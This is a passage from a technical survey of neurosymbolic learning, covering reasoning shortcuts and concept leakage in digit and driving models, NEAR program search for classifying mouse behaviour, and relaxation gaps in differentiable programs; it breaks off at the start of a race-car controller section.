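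Marra and colleagues describe a task with even less supervision. Each input has three images of digits, and the system is given only the requirement that the first digit plus the second equals the third, not the value of the sum. Reading every image as 0 meets this requirement, because 0 + 0 = 0.

If every valid triple occurs in the data and one network reads all the images, the only shortcut is to read every digit as 0. The triple 0 + 0 = 0 forces the network to read 0 as 0. The triples 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on force it to read each digit n as n times its reading of 1. If it read 1 as 2 or more, it would have to read 9 as at least 18, which is not a digit. It must therefore read 1 as either 0 or 1, and a single labelled image of any digit except 0 would rule out the shortcut.

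In ordinary digit addition, the training data include the sum. If every pair of digits occurs, there are no shortcuts, because 3 + 3 = 6 forces the network to read 3 as 3, and likewise for every other digit. With only the two examples 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, however, 10 × 6 = 60 readings fit. In one of them, the network reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading.

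These results again depend on reading each image separately. A network that reads both images together could, for instance, return the two digits in reverse order. For such a network, about 5 × 10⁷⁸ remappings give the right sums, even when the data include every pair of digits.

### What the theorems guarantee

For tasks without shortcuts, there is a guarantee that the right answers lead to the right concepts. The version in the overview by Marconato and colleagues makes these assumptions:

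- The answer depends on the image only through its true concepts.
- Each image determines its concepts, and each combination of concepts determines one answer.
- If the network divides its probability between two combinations that lead to different answers, the inference layer is less certain of any answer than it would be for the clearer of the two alone. DeepProbLog satisfies this condition, but some systems based on fuzzy logic may not.

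If there are no deterministic shortcuts, every extractor that fits the training answers as well as possible recovers the true concepts. This identifiability result concerns the best possible fit to unlimited data and does not guarantee that training will find that fit.

If several combinations of concepts lead to the same answer and the extractor can learn any function, even unlimited data is not enough to identify the true concepts. The loss on the concepts can then be arbitrarily large even when every answer is right.

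For limited data, the overview presents a theorem by Wang and colleagues. It applies to inputs of k objects that one network reads separately, and requires that k copies of one concept never give the same answer as k copies of another. The sum of two digits meets this requirement, since 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 differ, but XOR does not, since two 0s and two 1s both give 0. When the requirement holds and the error rate on answers approaches zero, the error rate on concepts is at most of the order of

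(error rate on answers)^(1/k)

For two digits, the bound on the fraction of misread digits scales with the square root of the error rate on sums. If 1 in 10,000 sums is wrong, the bound is about 1 in 100 digits, up to a constant factor. The number of examples that guarantees a concept error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε^k, so with two digits (k = 2), halving the error on digits takes about four times as many sums. Without the requirement, the network may misread every object and still get every answer right.

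The guarantee also depends on which pairs occur in the data. The argument for digit addition relies on pairs of equal digits, such as 3 + 3, so it fails if the data contain none.

### Right sums from the wrong digits

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) tested how often networks learn shortcuts. They compared DeepProbLog with Logic Tensor Networks, which replace true and false with degrees of truth, and with a version of the Semantic Loss. In that version, a neural layer predicts the answer, and a training penalty discourages concepts that contradict the correct answer.

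They first used sums of all 100 pairs of digits and, for each system, kept 30 runs that fit the data almost perfectly. When the network processed both images together, it learned a shortcut in 83 to 100 percent of these runs, depending on the system. It never learned one when it processed each image separately, as the theory predicts.

The next experiment used only 16 of the 100 pairs, and the network read each image separately. The pairs reduce to eight equations:

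- 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10, 4 + 8 = 12
- 1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10, 3 + 9 = 12

If the network reads 4 as t, the first four equations determine the other even digits. It has to read 6 as 10 − t, 8 as 12 − t, 0 as t − 4 and 2 as t − 2. Any t from 4 to 9 works. The odd digits leave one free choice of the same kind, so 6 × 6 = 36 readings fit. (The paper gives 49, but its equations have 36 solutions.) Of these, 25 misread every single digit. One of them exchanges the even and odd digits completely:

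| Digit in the image | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the network reads | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The results show F1 scores from 0 to 100, first for the sums and then for the digits:

| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| sums only | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
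| with reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| with labels for 4 and 9 | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| with labels and entropy term | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| with all three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

After training on sums only, all three systems misread almost every digit, although two of them got nearly all the sums right. Labels for 4 and 9 should in theory exclude every shortcut, because they fix both free choices, but on their own they had no effect in two of the systems. In Logic Tensor Networks, the labels interfered with the original training objective, so Marconato and colleagues gave them very little weight. The labels worked much better with an entropy term, which encourages the network to use all ten digits about equally often. Excluding the shortcuts in theory may therefore not be enough if training reaches a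 poorer solution.

In a third experiment, the network was trained on only three pairs of digits: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. If it learns only their sums, it can read 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4 and still get every sum right. If it learns only their products, it can read 2 as any number, because 2 appears only with 0. Only the correct reading gives the right sums and products.

| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
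|---|---|---|---|
| sums | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| products | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
| both | 100.0 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

Here the second task solved the problem in all three systems without a label for any digit.

### Real driving images

BDD-OIA is a dataset of real dashcam images. Its labels indicate which of four actions are possible (moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right) and which of 21 concepts are present, such as a green light, a pedestrian or an obstacle on the left. Marconato and colleagues wrote rules that connect the concepts with the actions. If every combination of concepts occurred, more than 10⁹⁰⁰ remappings of the concepts would keep all the actions correct, according to their formula.

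They trained DeepProbLog on 16,000 of these images, with the following F1 scores on the test images:

| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| actions | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| actions, with entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| actions and concept labels, with entropy term | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by 3. Someone who chose a system by its action score would therefore pick one with poor concepts. For some actions, the network trained only on actions mapped all combinations of concepts to a single combination.

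Shortcuts explain only part of the error, since the concept score stays near 60 even with labels for every concept. Labeling errors also contribute, as many images where a left turn is possible are annotated as lacking the concepts that would permit it.

### Remedies and what they cost

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy, but it takes a lot of work. In the worst case, people have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and misidentify the concepts in the rest. Processing each object separately reduces this problem, since a label for a digit then applies wherever the digit occurs. Separating digits is easy, but street scenes require locating the objects first, and errors in locating them add noise.

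Labelling a few examples per concept takes less work than full labelling. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) have the network assign concepts by similarity to these examples, called prototypes. If the concepts form separate clusters in the network's internal representation, one labelled example per concept reduces the number of shortcuts as much as full labelling does. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) also uses one labelled example per concept. But according to Marconato and colleagues' overview, neither full labels nor prototypes have removed all the shortcuts in BDD-OIA.

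Training on several tasks can replace concept labels, as it did with sums and products. If we train the network in the driving example on both the normal rule and the emergency rule, the only combinations it can still confuse without giving a wrong answer are "pedestrian only" and "both", so the number of remappings falls from 27 to 2² = 4. All four identify pedestrians correctly and differ only in whether they report a red light when there is also a pedestrian. But the second task has to be well chosen. If we also ask whether the first digit is greater than the second in the examples 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, we exclude the misreading given earlier, but the network can still read 4, 5, 3 and 2 as 3, 6, 4 and 1 and answer correctly.

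Reconstruction requires a second network to rebuild the image from the concepts. This excludes remappings that merge different combinations, because the second network can't rebuild different images from the same concepts, and it reduces the 27 remappings in the driving example to 3! = 6. But it can't exclude a swap, which loses no information, so it did not help with the even and odd digits. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) had already shown a digit-adding network that reconstructed its input from the wrong concepts. Reconstruction is also hard to apply to street scenes, where the second network would have to redraw a pedestrian against a complicated background.

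Designers can sometimes change the rules instead. For example, they can add a rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once. This would prevent the network from classifying a pedestrian as a red light when the light is green, provided the network recognises green lights and the data include images of pedestrians at green lights. Adding a rule requires no labels, but someone must notice the ambiguity, and the overview lists no experiments that measure the effect. Designers cannot do this for digit addition, because any change to the rule would change what addition means.

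How a system connects its network to the rules can also affect shortcuts. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) tie each network output to exactly one logical symbol. They report significantly fewer shortcuts on digit tasks than with earlier methods based on soft probabilities.

When shortcuts remain, a system can still indicate which concepts are doubtful. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) trains several extractors and encourages them to find different solutions. One may read pedestrians as red lights while another does the opposite, but all of them have to recognise green lights. Averaging their outputs gives low confidence for pedestrians and red lights and high confidence for green lights. Five to ten extractors were enough for a large improvement over ordinary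 systems, although training time grows in proportion to their number. Choosing the doubtful concepts for labelling can also reduce the labelling effort. Agreement between the extractors doesn't prove that a concept is right, since they may all have found the same shortcut.

A single network usually can't represent this kind of uncertainty. In the XOR task, an input that shows 1 and 0 should get a probability of one half for (1, 0) and one half for (0, 1). Most systems treat the bits as independent, so a probability of one half for each bit gives a quarter to each of the four pairs, including (1, 1) and (0, 0), which lead to the wrong answer. Training therefore pushes the network towards confidence in one reading, whether or not it is correct.

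### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

A concept bottleneck model also predicts named concepts first and computes the answer from them. Unlike the systems above, it is usually trained with human labels for the concepts, and its last step is a simple learned layer instead of a fixed rule. The labels counteract shortcuts, but the learned layer makes concept leakage more likely. Leakage occurs when a concept score contains information beyond the concept it is named after.

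Suppose a car at a traffic light should brake gently if the light is red, and hard if there is also a pedestrian on the road. Its model has only one concept, `red_light`. The network might return 0.1 when the light is not red, 0.7 when it is red, and 0.95 when it is red and there is a pedestrian. All three scores are correct as yes-or-no judgements about the light. But the learned layer can use the score to detect pedestrians, by braking hard whenever it exceeds 0.9. A reader of the trace would see only that the car braked hard for a red light.

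Concept accuracy cannot reveal this, because it compares only the rounded scores with the labels. A better test is to round the scores before passing them on. In this example, the car would then brake hard at every red light, which shows that the decimals mattered. The car would also brake hard if a user tried to correct the model by setting `red_light` to 1.

According to *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, concept bottleneck models remain prone to leakage when concept labels are scarce. A fixed rule leaves less room for leakage, because an `or` cannot treat scores above 0.9 as a separate signal. Some models add an explicit channel for extra information. One bottleneck model in Marconato and colleagues' BDD-OIA comparison learns unnamed concepts alongside the named ones. It scored 70.8 on actions and 62.1 on concepts, about as well as any system in the comparison, but the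 named concepts alone don't account for its decisions.

Learning the last step creates new shortcuts. If the correct rule for two bits is OR and that rule is fixed, a network that swaps 0 and 1 gets some answers wrong. If the system also learns the rule, it can combine the swapped bits with NAND, which is false only when both inputs are 1, and get every answer right. Concept labels would exclude the swap, but the overview notes that even accurate concepts do not guarantee that the system learns the right rule.

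### Proofs about the wrong pedestrians

Some formal verification methods can prove properties stated in terms of concepts, such as "the vehicle always stops for pedestrians". They need a definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, which nobody can write by hand, so they use a trained network as the definition. The software translates both this network and the system being verified into logic, then checks whether the property holds.

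Under the emergency rule `stop = pedestrian(image)`, the verifier has to prove that the ambulance from the first example stops whenever `pedestrian` is true. The proof is correct, but the network never returns true for `pedestrian`, so the property holds trivially while the ambulance drives towards people on the road.

Such a proof gives information about real pedestrians only when combined with a measurement. If tests on labelled images show that `pedestrian` misses 2 percent of pedestrians, the proof implies that the ambulance stops for the other 98 percent, at least on images like those in the test. Proofs that hold for every possible output of the neural modules, like those in the first section, don't need a measurement, but they can't establish anything specific to pedestrians.

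### Do pretrained models solve the problem?

The theory above mostly assumes that a network learns its concepts from the task's answers alone. Many systems now start from a model already trained on huge numbers of captioned images. Marconato and colleagues expect this to help, because such pretraining resembles a mixture of concept labels and training on many tasks. A model that confused pedestrians with red lights would match many captions to the wrong images.

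The 2025 studies they cite are less encouraging. Vision-language models failed to identify some basic visual concepts, so labeling concepts with them can add considerable noise. Language models that wrote both the concepts and the program for a task sometimes reached high accuracy even though their symbols were badly grounded. Marra and colleagues warn that bottleneck models that take their concepts from a pretrained model can inherit that model's mismatches.

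Newer models probably make fewer such errors, as the results on graph diagrams in *Seeing vs. Counting* suggest. But a graph's connections are clearly defined, so those results don't show how well a model would ground a concept like "obstacle on the left". Marconato and colleagues consider it an open question whether pretrained models themselves learn reasoning shortcuts.

A good initial grounding can also deteriorate during training on final answers, as happened with the Reader of Cao and colleagues. Freezing the pretrained network prevents this, and a similar step kept NS-CL from classifying shapes by colour. However, a frozen network also keeps its initial errors, so its concepts still need testing on labelled images from the new task.

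## Classifying mouse behaviour with short differentiable programs

Reasoning shortcuts arise because a network has to learn what the symbols in a program stand for. In the study of animal behaviour, many symbols have a meaning before any learning starts. Tracking software turns a video into positions, and simple formulas turn the positions into speeds, accelerations and distances, which a program can refer to by name. *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics* (Shah, Zhan and colleagues, 2020) introduced NEAR, a method for finding such programs. The learned parts are simple enough that a reader can work out by hand what a published program computes and compare it with the paper's explanation.

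CRIM13, one of the datasets, consists of videos in which an intruder mouse joins a resident mouse in its cage. Behaviour experts labelled every frame with one of 12 actions or "other". One task is to decide for each frame whether the resident is sniffing any part of the intruder. For each frame, the program receives four coordinates and 15 quantities derived from them. The tracking reduces each mouse to a single point, so no feature gives the position of its nose.

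### A language of measurements

NEAR's programs use a small DSL:

| Construct | What it does |
|---|---|
| `DistAffine`, `AccAffine`, `VelocityAffine`, `PositionAffine` | selects the features of one kind, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds a learned constant |
| `add`, `multiply` | ordinary arithmetic |
| `if ... then ... else` | chooses between two expressions (approximately, as explained below) |
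| `map` | applies a function to every frame |
| `mapprefix` | applies a function to the first frame, then to the first two, and so on |
| `SlidingWindowAverage` | averages over recent frames |

An affine module is a single layer with no nonlinearity, about the simplest neural module possible. The name `DistAffine` correctly indicates that the module receives only distances, but not what it does with them. Two calls to `DistAffine` in the same program can have different weights, so that one score rises with distance and the other falls.

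### Searching with a network in the gaps

Unlike HOUDINI, NEAR also evaluates incomplete programs. It fills each gap with a neural network, trains the result, and uses its error as an optimistic estimate of the error the finished program could achieve.

The goal is to minimise the sum of two costs:

total cost = s(α) + ζ(α, θ)

Here α is the architecture of the program and θ its parameters. The structural cost s(α) is the sum of a fixed cost for each grammar rule in the program, so longer programs have a higher structural cost. The error ζ is based on the F1 score. For each partial program u, the search algorithm A* adds the structural cost so far, g(u), to an estimate of the remaining cost, h(u), and it always extends the partial program with the lowest sum.

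Suppose the search has two partial programs, each with a structural cost of 0.02. The first is an `if` with three gaps, and its error is 0.52 when neural networks fill them. The second averages one gap over time, and its error is 0.70 when a network fills the gap. Adding cost and error gives 0.54 and 0.72, so A* extends the first. If this leads to a complete program with a total cost of 0.60, the search can drop the second without trying any of its completions, because even a flexible network in its gap did worse.

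This is safe only if h(u) never exceeds the true remaining cost J(u), a property that computer scientists call admissibility. Shah and colleagues argue that their estimate is nearly admissible:

- Any completion of u puts some function into each gap.
- A large enough network can imitate these functions closely. The error with the best networks is therefore at most a small amount ε above the error of the best completion.
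- A real completion also has to pay for its additional grammar rules. The estimate leaves out this cost, which is never negative, so the omission can only lower it.

Together, these steps give h(u) ≤ J(u) + ε, so A* returns a program whose total cost is within ε of the lowest possible.

The guarantee assumes that the networks are large enough and well trained. In the mouse tasks, the networks had only 6 to 15 units and were trained for six passes through the data. The search also kept at most eight partial programs at a time, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such limits sacrifice completeness. Very powerful networks would not help either, because if they could fit the data perfectly from any partial program, every estimate would be zero and the search would have no guidance. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020) suggested measuring how admissible the estimates are and testing whether the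 search recovers a known program, but the published paper reports neither.

### Results against a recurrent network

Shah and colleagues also tested NEAR on a second mouse task, "other", on the actions of pairs of fruit flies, and on finding which basketball player has the ball. They combined it with A* and with a depth-first search that also discards unpromising branches. These are the F1 scores, averaged over three runs:

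| Method | Sniff | Other | Flies | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | 0.221 | 0.762 | 0.863 | 0.857 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.181 | 0.768 | 0.868 | 0.853 |
| NEAR, depth-first | 0.446 | 0.768 | 0.892 | 0.903 |
| NEAR, A* | 0.369 | 0.764 | 0.885 | 0.918 |
| Recurrent network | 0.481 | 0.785 | 0.964 | 0.950 |

NEAR clearly outperformed enumeration on sniffing and basketball, but only barely on "other". Shah and colleagues report that NEAR scored at most 10 percent below the recurrent network, although the A* version lost 11 points on sniffing. The A* version's sniffing scores also had a standard deviation of 0.114 across the three runs, so it is uncertain which of the two versions of NEAR is better.

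On sniffing, enumeration was more accurate than depth-first NEAR (85.1 percent versus 82.9 percent), although NEAR's F1 score was twice as high. When most frames show no sniffing, a program can have high accuracy while missing much of the behaviour.

### Short programs and accurate programs

Users can make NEAR prefer shorter programs by multiplying the structural cost by a larger number λ. With λ = 8, it found this program for sniffing:

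`mapprefix(SlidingWindowAverage(PositionAffine))`

According to Shah and colleagues, the program predicts sniffing when the intruder is near the right side of the cage and both mice are near the bottom. A person can understand this program at once, but its F1 score is only 0.22. It describes where in the frame sniffing tended to happen, not sniffing itself. Anyone who reads the program can tell that this shortcut would be useless in a different cage.

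With λ = 1, NEAR found a program with a depth of 8 instead of 2:

`map(add(PositionAffine, if add(VelocityAffine, DistAffine) > 0 then VelocityAffine else DistAffine))`

The program's F1 score is 0.46, almost the same as the recurrent network's 0.48. Shah and colleagues call it more difficult to interpret. On their reading, it starts from the same kind of position bias, then uses velocity if the mice are close together and slow, and distance otherwise. They print the program without its weights, so readers cannot check this. The program therefore still depends partly on where the mice are in the cage, and readers are less likely to notice this.

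Length is not the only thing that makes a program hard to read. A later tutorial on another set of mouse videos, Neurosymbolic Learning's *Notebook 3*, compares two programs of the same shape:

`Window13Avg(Or(MinResNoseKeypointDistSelect, AccelerationSelect))`

`Window13Avg(Or(AtomToAtomModule, AtomToAtomModule))`

The first program's modules use the distance to the resident's nose and the accelerations. The second program's modules are small neural networks that receive all the features. The programs' F1 scores were 0.60 and 0.71, respectively, compared with 0.76 for a recurrent network. Each figure comes from a single run, but the second program probably scored higher because of its neural modules, whose names don't indicate what they detect.

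### The "sniff" program by hand

Shah and colleagues did print the weights of one program for sniffing. Let d be the distance between the mice and a₁ to a₄ the four acceleration features. For every frame, the program computes:

- condition: 0.0217d − 0.2785
- `then`: −0.0007a₁ + 0.0055a₂ + 0.0051a₃ − 0.0025a₄ + 3.7426
- `else`: −0.2143d + 1.822

The condition is positive when d is greater than 0.2785/0.0217 = 12.8. According to Shah and colleagues, the program classifies mice as sniffing if they are close together, or if they are further apart and the difference between their accelerations is small. Its accuracy is 0.87, compared with 0.89 for the recurrent network.

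But the program doesn't choose between the branches. An abrupt switch would interfere with gradient descent, so NEAR uses a relaxation, a weighted average of both branches:

score = σ(β × condition) × `then` + (1 − σ(β × condition)) × `else`

The sigmoid σ turns the condition into a weight between 0 and 1, and β controls how abruptly this weight changes. Shah and colleagues set β to 1 in all their experiments. At d = 50, the condition equals 0.8065, so the `then` branch has a weight of 69 percent and the `else` branch has 31 percent.

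To see what difference this makes, assume that all accelerations are zero and that a positive score means "sniff". The `then` branch is then always 3.74:

| Distance | Weight of `then` | Value of `else` | Score with an exact `if` | Score with the blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.12 |
| 10 | 48% | −0.32 | −0.32 | 1.65 |
| 20 | 54% | −2.46 | 3.74 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 69% | −8.89 | 3.74 | −0.16 |
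| 100 | 87% | −19.61 | 3.74 | 0.68 |

The two versions disagree at distances of 10 and 50. With an exact `if`, the answer is "sniff" below 8.5, "not sniff" from 8.5 to 12.8, and "sniff" above that. With the blend, it is "sniff" up to about 40, "not sniff" from 40 to 73, and "sniff" above 73.

At d = 50, the authors' reading gives "sniff", because the accelerations do not differ. This agrees with the exact version but not with the blend that NEAR trained. The reading is also an implausible account of sniffing, since it implies that two motionless mice at opposite ends of the cage are sniffing.

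The explanation of the accelerations also overstates what the program can do. An affine function cannot test whether a difference is small, because if a large difference in one direction lowers the score, an equally large difference in the other direction raises it. For example, raising a₂ by 1,000 adds 5.5 to the `then` branch and makes "sniff" more likely.

In Shah and colleagues' formula, the blend approaches an ordinary `if` as β becomes large. With β = 10, the `then` branch would have a weight of over 99.9 percent at d = 50. With β = 0, both branches have a weight of one half whatever the condition is. The paper says instead that the blend approaches an `if` as β tends to 0, which would be correct if the formula divided by β, as formulas with a "temperature" usually do. Training could have had the same effect as a larger β by increasing the weights in the condition, but it left them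 small.

Neither the paper nor the main readme of the public code, *NEAR (Neural Admissible Relaxation) Heuristic for Differentiable Program Learning*, gives the unit of distance or specifies which sign means "sniff". The sign convention assumed here is probably right, because the opposite one would make the program classify touching mice as not sniffing, which contradicts the paper's interpretation. However, the task has two output labels and each printed function returns a single number, so the printed program may omit part of the final decision.

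The unknown unit of d is a bigger problem. If d is a raw distance, values like 50 may be common. But in Neurosymbolic Learning's *Notebook 1*, from the same tutorial, the features are normalised. If the CRIM13 distances were also normalised, to values between −3 and 3 for example, the condition would be negative in every frame. An exact `if` would always take the `else` branch, and the blend would always give the `then` branch a weight of 41 to 45 percent. The program would appear to distinguish two cases but would treat every frame nearly the same way. The small weights on the accelerations are inconclusive evidence of large raw values.

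### When smooth programs become exact

The discretisation gap is the difference in performance between a relaxed program and its exact version. Shah and colleagues report no scores for their programs with an exact `if`, so the size of the gap for "sniff" is unknown. Studies of other systems show that the gap can be large.

Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, studied programs that control simulated robots and simple games. An earlier method, π-PRL, relaxes both the branches and the choice of program. During training, the controller is a weighted mixture of many programs. Afterwards, π-PRL keeps only the most probable program, replaces its sigmoids with exact thresholds and trains it further. The rewards below are averages over three runs (higher is better):

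| Task | π-PRL, relaxed | π-PRL, made exact | π-PRL, after more training | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 |
| Ant CrossMaze | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 |
| Pusher2D | −82 | −103 | −80 | −79 |

In HalfCheetah Hurdle and Ant CrossMaze, the exact program failed, and further training recovered only part of the lost performance. Results varied greatly between runs, especially in HalfCheetah Hurdle, but performance dropped in all four tasks. The relaxed controller had used programs that the final step discarded, so the readable program described that controller poorly.

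DiPRL avoids most of this by making the mixture concentrate on one program during training. It penalises the mixture's entropy H, which is zero when a single program has all the weight. Hu, Zhang and Baier prove that the total weight of the discarded programs is at most 1 − exp(−H). For example, if two programs have weights 0.9 and 0.1, H is 0.33 and the discarded weight is 0.1, below the bound of 0.28. If the penalty is too high, training settles on a poor program too early, so DiPRL adjusts the penalty automatically.

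The proof covers only the choice of program. It leaves the sigmoids inside the `if` statements unchanged, and the entropy penalty does not sharpen them. The proof therefore does not cover a gap like the one in the "sniff" program, which has a single fixed architecture and an entropy of zero.

For logical rules, the gap can be removed completely. Many systems that learn rules replace true and false with numbers from 0 to 1, and compute "x and y" as xy and "x or y" as x + y − xy. *Logic of Hypotheses* (Bizzaro and Daniele, 2025) shows how this relaxation goes wrong when a rule has to choose between two conditions, a and b. Suppose the learned weights are 0.6 for a and 0.4 for b, and the inputs are a = 0.7 and b = 0. The relaxed rule gives 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which rounds to false. If we round the weights and inputs first, the rule selects a, which is true.

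Bizzaro and Daniele's system computes "and" as the minimum and "or" as the maximum, as in Gödel logic. The same rule then gives max(min(0.6, 0.7), min(0.4, 0)) = 0.6, which rounds to true. Minimum and maximum always return one of their inputs, and rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so rounding the inputs gives the same result as rounding the output. The relaxed and exact rules therefore agree on every input, except when a value is exactly 0.5. Training with minimum and maximum tends to get stuck, so they add random noise to the parameters.

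Bizzaro and Daniele compared their system with MLLP, which uses products, on 12 standard datasets. MLLP's mean F1 score fell from 0.87 to 0.84 when its rules were made exact, while their system scored 0.85 in both forms. Making the rules exact lowered MLLP's score from 0.83 to 0.74 on a chess dataset but raised it from 0.69 to 0.75 on one about bank marketing. A harder task was to learn from images of noughts-and-crosses boards whether X had won. A network of soft logic gates scored 0.96, but only 0.37 after conversion to exact gates. The best version of Bizzaro and Daniele's system scored 0.97 with its image network and 0.99 when they evaluated the extracted formula.

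The same idea would work for the "sniff" program if its branches returned degrees of truth instead of unbounded scores. At d = 50, a sigmoid turns the branch values of 3.74 and −8.89 into 0.98 and 0.0001. The result is max(min(0.69, 0.98), min(0.31, 0.0001)) = 0.69, or "sniff", as with an exact `if`. In the original blend, the `else` branch determines the result despite its lower weight because its score is so negative. But the new version would compute a different function, so it would need its own training and might be less accurate.

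An exact rule can still be too long to read. On a dataset of telescope signals, Bizzaro and Daniele's formulas averaged 31 clauses, and MLLP's averaged 74.

### What behavioural scientists can do with the programs

Neuroscientists often disagree about when a behaviour such as an attack begins or ends. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues (2021) described such disagreements by fitting a program to each annotator's labels and comparing the programs. In *Neurosymbolic Programming for Science*, Sun, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues (2022) explain that these programs replace `map` and `fold` with a Morlet filter, a wave-shaped set of weights over time. Researchers can interpret the filter as how an annotator responds to changes in a feature over the surrounding frames. For example, one annotator's program might depend on the distance between the mice and another's on their speed, which would give a laboratory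 a specific difference to discuss.

Such a program predicts an annotator's labels, but the annotator may have used other cues that correlate with the program's features. A laboratory could test this by asking two annotators to label clips that their programs classify differently.

In the annotator study, people had already named the behaviours, but Zhan and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Neurosymbolic Encoders*, look for new categories in unlabelled data. Their system has an encoder that compresses a recording into a short code and a decoder that is trained to rebuild the recording from that code. The decoder is an ordinary neural network, but the encoder includes a program from a DSL, so each category is explicitly defined in terms of measured features. Training needs extra constraints to stop the codes from becoming uninformative. According to Sun and colleagues, adding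 domain knowledge in this way produced more meaningful categories than purely neural methods.

Sun and colleagues also describe editing a program to correct errors caused by a change in the experimental setup. If an experimenter changes the size of the area where the mice interact, the mice's relative size in the video changes too, and classifiers make errors. If all distances come out twice as large, for example, halving both distance weights in the "sniff" program restores its original behaviour, provided the other features stay the same. A recurrent network can't be edited in a comparable way. The correction would be harder for a program that depends on positions in the cage, because its bias toward one side may not apply to the new cage.

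Most of the evidence for these benefits comes from the developers. Sun, who led the review of scientific uses, also lists contributions to NEAR and the annotator study in a doctoral thesis (Sun, 2023). The comparisons with recurrent networks measure how well the programs predict human labels, not whether scientists understand behaviour better from reading them. A NeurIPS reviewer found the interpretability of NEAR's programs underexplored, and Shah and colleagues left evaluating it in real applications to future work. Hu, Zhang and Baier plan a study with human readers. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that domain experts may find the programs hard to interpret.

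### Several programs for the same behaviour

The three published programs for sniffing use different features. The shortest uses only positions, the deepest adds velocity and distance, and the one with printed weights uses distance and acceleration. The deepest program nearly matched the recurrent network without using acceleration, so acceleration is probably not essential to recognising a sniff.

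These programs differ in accuracy, but even equally accurate ones can have different structures. For the "other" class, depth-first NEAR and the genetic algorithm both had a mean F1 score of 0.768, but their programs had average depths of 1.3 and 3 respectively. A* scored 0.764 with an average depth of 2.7, though the depth varied considerably across its three runs. A scientist who ran the search only once would not learn that a quite different program fits just as well.

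One cause is that many of the features are related. Distance, speed and acceleration all derive from the same four coordinates, so different programs can often capture the same pattern using different measurements. As with the correlated features in CLEVR-Hans, the data may not determine which measurement matters.

Even with a fixed architecture, some parameters cannot be interpreted on their own. In the deepest sniff program, adding 5 to the constant in `PositionAffine` and subtracting 5 from the constants in both branches leaves every score unchanged. A sum of two BounceGrad modules has the same ambiguity. A large constant in one module is therefore not evidence of its importance, although Shah and colleagues cite the "large bias" of the `else` branch when explaining the program whose weights they print.

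Even when the correct rule is known, as in noughts and crosses, systems can learn different formulas. Eight clauses, one for each winning line of three squares, are enough to determine whether X has won. MLLP's exact rules averaged exactly this size. Bizzaro and Daniele's formulas averaged 12.2 clauses of 3.5 conditions each, even though their system had an F1 score of 0.99. A person reading one of these longer formulas would learn a rule that is almost always right but contains more than the rules of the game.

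The basketball data offer a similar opportunity to check a learned program, because a domain expert wrote the function that produced the labels. NEAR's program for finding the player with the ball adds an affine function of the players' positions to one of the ball's position, then squares the sum. Shah and colleagues interpret this as a distance, but whether it is one depends on the weights. For a player at 3 and the ball at 5, (3 − 5)² is a squared distance but (3 + 5)² isn't. Shah and colleagues don't compare the learned program with the expert's function, a comparison that would show whether NEAR had found the actual rule.

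Repeating the search shows how much the programs vary. Shah and colleagues stress repeated runs when classifying sniffing, and Sun and colleagues list reproducible interpretations as a requirement for scientific use. A feature that appears in every good program is a better candidate for a real cue than one that appears in a single program. But the searches could all select the same misleading feature, such as the side of the cage where the mice usually met. Recordings from a differently arranged cage would be a better test, because the programs would then make different predictions.

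## Race-car controllers distilled from neural policies

NEAR fits its programs to labels from human experts. An algorithm can also fit a program to a trained network's decisions, and people can then use the program to replace or explain the network. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) did this for a simulated racing car. They printed the resulting programs with all their numbers, so a reader can check by arithmetic what each line does.

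The car drives in TORCS, the Open Racing Car Simulator. Its controller receives readings from 29 sensors, such as the engine speed and the car's position on the track, and sets the gas pedal and the steering wheel. In reinforcement learning, a function from observations to actions is called a policy, and training adjusts it to collect as much reward as possible. Here the reward depends on the car's speed, its angle to the track and its distance from the centre line.

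### Imitating a neural driver

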